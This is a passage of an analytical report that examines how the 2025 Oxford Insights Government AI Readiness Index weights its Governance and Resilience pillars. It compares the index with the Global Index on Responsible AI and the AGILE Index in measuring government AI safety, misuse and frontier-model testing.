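The shares in the last column follow from the published scores. A plain average of the six pillars would give the United Kingdom 80.91, but its published total is 77.75. The weights in the table produce that figure:

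0.10 × 100 + 0.25 × 72.49 + 0.15 × 92.27 + 0.15 × 68.93 + 0.25 × 68.46 + 0.10 × 83.30 = 77.75

The same weights reproduce 13 of the 15 other country totals in the regional chapters to within 0.01 points. The exceptions are Australia and New Zealand, whose printed totals are probably left over from the December version. Australia's printed total of 73.11 is too low for its rank of ninth, since Canada came 12th with 74.66.

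Governance and Resilience together make up a quarter of the total, three times the share of the old governance-and-ethics dimension. But Resilience alone still carries little weight. If the United Kingdom had scored zero on it and kept its other scores, its total would have been 69.42, enough for 23rd place out of 195.

The January correction changed some scores considerably. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the original ranks, with China sixth, South Korea eighth and the Philippines 49th. The correction moved China to eighth, South Korea to fifth and the Philippines to 43rd. It also raised the Philippines' Governance score from 70.84 (Context.ph, 2026) to 83.34. Press reports from December are therefore a poor source for this edition. The corrected text still describes the Philippines as rising seven places, although the new rank makes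 the rise 13 places.

By late October 2026, no 2026 edition had replaced these scores, and the Oxford Insights website still presented the 2025 index as current. In August, the company had invited governments to submit evidence on their own work.

### What Governance and Resilience reward

The Governance pillar has three parts: principles that protect people's rights and society's interests, public sector practices that apply those principles, and an environment that helps organisations comply with changing rules. Some governments regulate AI by law and others through "soft law", such as voluntary guidelines, and Iida and colleagues' framework allows for both.

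The report does not list its 69 indicators, but the regional chapters mention some of what the researchers counted. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 14 countries were preparing ethical principles for AI, and only Namibia had published guidelines. Yet Namibia scored 52.88 for Governance, far below Nigeria (78.13) and Rwanda (78.75). Publishing ethical guidelines must therefore carry less weight than the rest of the pillar combined, much as it did before 2025.

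One part of Resilience covers the transition to an economy and society that use AI widely, and the other covers safety and security. Under safety and security, Iida and colleagues mention national AI safety institutes and membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI. They also count 13 Sub-Saharan countries whose strategies promise to monitor risks, and four of those strategies set out a detailed method. Kenya, the region's only member of the network, came 68th in the world overall but 18th for Resilience, with a score of 70.74, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands.

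But much of the Resilience pillar seems to have little to do with AI. Kiribati, a small Pacific state, scored zero for Policy Capacity and 10.39 for Governance, yet its 41.58 for Resilience was higher than Malaysia's 38.33 and Thailand's 37.35. Kiribati is unlikely to have prepared for AI risks better than Malaysia, so the pillar probably includes general social or environmental measures, or estimates for missing data, that give a country points whatever it does about AI.

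### Five countries compared

| Country | Overall rank | Governance | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 82.50 | 78.28 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 92.27 | 83.30 |
| China | 8 | 91.14 | 77.34 |
| Estonia | 21 | 90.00 | 64.38 |
| Vietnam | 45 | 88.05 | 43.28 |

Fewer than ten points separate the five countries on Governance, and the United States comes last. In the 2020 pilot, Estonia ranked first and China last, 45.4 points apart. China is now slightly ahead of Estonia on Governance and 13 points ahead on Resilience.

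Iida and colleagues write that their measures capture whether governments achieve the benefits of AI while upholding people's rights and freedoms. But rights and freedoms probably count for little in the Governance pillar, since Saudi Arabia scored 93.21 there, more than the United Kingdom. The pillar seems to record mainly rules and institutions. China, for example, updated its framework for classifying AI risks in 2025, and Vietnam was drafting an AI law. A resident of either country might care more about whether the state itself follows such rules.

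China's result also shows how little actual use the index captures. China scored 49.02 for Public Sector Adoption, well below Uganda (70.84) and Mongolia (69.40). Iida and colleagues say that China's overall position probably understates its capabilities, partly because outsiders have little access to data on deployment. This repeats the explanation from 2019, but now for a pillar that is supposed to cover use.

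### Four safety concerns

AI safety covers several problems that require different evidence. A government may run systems that are unreliable or biased. It may also spy on or persecute people with systems that work well. Criminals, companies or hostile states may misuse AI. Developers may lose control of an advanced system, so that it acts against their intentions and they cannot correct or stop it.

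The table matches these concerns with the closest measures in each version of Oxford Insights' work and shows whether each measure records a document, an institution or an outcome.

| Concern | 2020 sub-index | 2020–2024 dimension | 2025 pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable or biased government systems | Inequality (social outcome) | Ethics framework (document) | Governance principles and public sector practices (documents, institutions) |
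| Misuse by the state | Freedom on the Net (outcome) | Data protection law (document); accountability (outcome, as experts perceive it) | Governance principles on rights (documents) |
| Misuse by others | Surveillance companies (weak proxy) | Cybersecurity commitments (documents, institutions) | Monitoring of security risks (documents, institutions) |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | None | None | Safety institutes and network membership (institutions) |

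The few outcomes in the table all describe societies rather than AI systems.

The 2020 column has gaps partly because the pilot had no dimension for the OECD principle on robustness, security and safety. A government could have run a benefits system that failed every week, or that outsiders could easily manipulate, without losing a point on the sub-index.

The 2025 pillars are broader, but documents and institutions are still weak evidence of whether AI systems are reliable. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, based on a survey of 60 economies, describes much government use as informal and limited to individual tasks. Access to AI tools is outpacing formal guidance, a problem the World Bank calls "shadow AI". The existence of an ethics framework doesn't show whether, for example, benefits officers are putting claimants' files through a chatbot.

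Counting institutions also does little to distinguish rich countries, because most already have one. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* found that 30 of 36 countries had at least one institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector. It also found that 32 countries trained public servants to support AI in government, but only 13 offered training on using it in public services. A yes-or-no indicator would give the 30 countries with an institution the same mark, although the skills and data behind those institutions vary widely.

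### What a government earns by testing frontier models

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable AI systems, for dangerous abilities. It is also the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its testing is relevant to both misuse and loss of control, and no indicator in the index covered such testing before 2025.

The new edition almost certainly gives the United Kingdom some credit. Iida and colleagues attribute the Pacific's fifth place for Resilience to Australia and New Zealand having set up safety institutes and joined the international network. If Oxford Insights spread its 69 indicators evenly over the six pillars and weighted them equally within each one, a single Resilience indicator would be worth about 0.87 points of the total score, roughly half of what an ethics framework earned under the old method.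 That amount could still affect the British rank, since the Netherlands, in fourth place, was about 0.6 points behind.

Governments appear to get this credit for having an institute, whatever the institute does. Nothing in the regional chapters suggests that a government scores higher for testing more models or getting access to them before release. If the indicator is yes-or-no, New Zealand's institute would presumably score the same as Britain's, so the United Kingdom's 19-point lead on Resilience (83.30 to 64.30) would come from something else.

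Denmark came first in the Resilience ranking with 90.01, ahead of France and the United Kingdom. It may well be the country best prepared for the effects of AI on jobs and public life, but few people would name it as the one doing most to examine frontier models.

Law on frontier AI is just as hard to fit into a ranking of national governments. California's SB 53, which Iida and colleagues call the first American regulation of frontier AI, requires developers of frontier models to monitor risks and disclose information about them. Because it is a state law, it is unclear whether it adds to the United States' score.

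### Evidence of implementation and misuse

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to recording what governments do in practice. It covers 135 countries and draws on a network of researchers who collected more than 68,000 data points. For each topic, the researchers recorded whether a government had a framework, whether the framework was binding, and whether there was evidence that the government had acted on it.

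That last step addresses the main weakness of counting documents. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a framework was active, and 45% in the Global South, their term for developing economies. Their standard is generous, because a workshop can count as implementation. Seventy countries had held training courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body.

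The index has five equally weighted dimensions, one of which is Trust and Safety. Its four policy indicators cover safety and security, access to redress, impact assessments, and misinformation and violence that AI makes easier. Policy indicators account for 60% of each dimension, so each of these four is worth about 3% of the total score before any penalty:

1/5 × 0.60 × 1/4 = 0.03

The indicator for safety and security is therefore worth more than three times the estimate for a single Resilience indicator. But it covers national frameworks and government action, and Adams and colleagues do not assess individual AI systems or the conduct of AI companies. They criticise governments for treating safety as a technical problem while neglecting human harm. Only 49 of the 135 countries had a framework on misinformation and violence.

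The biggest difference from Oxford Insights' method is a penalty for government misuse of AI. Researchers looked for credible reports that a government had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as biometric surveillance, social scoring or discrimination in public services. They found such reports for 35 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

Nine of the 14 countries that scored 90 or more on Oxford Insights' Governance pillar are on the misuse list: China, France, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Portugal, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United Kingdom. About a quarter of all the countries that Adams and colleagues assessed are on the list. Governments with advanced AI have more opportunity to misuse it and also tend to write more rules, so the overlap does not mean that good governance scores cause misuse.

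Detection is also uneven, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge. Misuse is easier to document where governments disclose their systems and journalists can investigate them. Estonia and Vietnam are not on the list, but Vietnam's absence doesn't show that its government uses AI with more restraint than the British government. The penalty is limited, so a government responsible for serious abuses can still score fairly well.

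Adams and colleagues name 15 countries that have both a policy on how public bodies buy AI and a government initiative to go with it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand but not China, Estonia or Vietnam. Yet New Zealand scored 71.88 on Oxford Insights' Governance pillar, 16 points less than Vietnam. Vietnam's score has some basis, since it and China are among the 13 jurisdictions in the Global South with some framework or initiative on disclosing government AI systems. But New Zealand has the better record on procurement, a safeguard that applies before a public body starts using a system.

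The Global Index on Responsible AI also credits governments for laws they did not write alone. It counted the European Union's AI Act and other EU rules as binding frameworks for member states on ten indicators. It assessed implementation country by country, which limits how much the shared rules affect scores.

### Risk exposure

*AGILE Index 2025* (2025) considers how exposed each country is to AI risk. The AI Governance International Evaluation (AGILE) Index started with 14 countries in 2024 and now covers 40, with 43 indicators in four pillars.

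The safeguards a country needs depend on its exposure to AI. A small regulator that can oversee a few simple systems in public bodies may be overstretched if thousands of agencies use AI. In Oxford Insights' index, the Public Sector Adoption pillar and the Development and Diffusion pillar together make up 40% of the total, so wider use of AI raises a country's score. Wider use also means more systems could fail, but the index does not adjust the Governance or Resilience scores for this.

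### The case for a narrower aim

Oxford Insights built the index to assess public administration, not to rank countries by their defences against dangerous AI, and others in the field understand it that way. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) lists it among indexes of AI development and adoption, and places the Global Index on Responsible AI among those of governance and responsibility. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes the Global Index as a complement to readiness rankings.

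There is also a practical argument against including an indicator for testing frontier models. Nearly all of the 195 countries would score zero, since most governments buy or adapt AI built by companies in other countries. In the foreword to the 2025 edition, the chief executive of Oxford Insights distinguishes a handful of "model makers" from the "model takers" that have to manage the effects. Advice on procurement, data and staff training is probably more useful to a ministry in Fiji or Zambia than a low score for not testing models it can't access.

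This is a good defence of the editions up to 2024. It is weaker for the 2025 edition, because Oxford Insights chose to include harm to society and risks to national security, so it is fair to ask how well the index measures them. Oxford Insights has since written about frontier risk in articles such as *The case for bilateral AI safety* (September 2026).

The index's narrower aim also justifies only some of the gaps. It is a fair reason to leave out loss of control, and perhaps much of the misuse of AI by criminals and foreign states. But biased welfare algorithms and unlawful police surveillance are failures of public administration, so an index of public administration could be expected to cover them.
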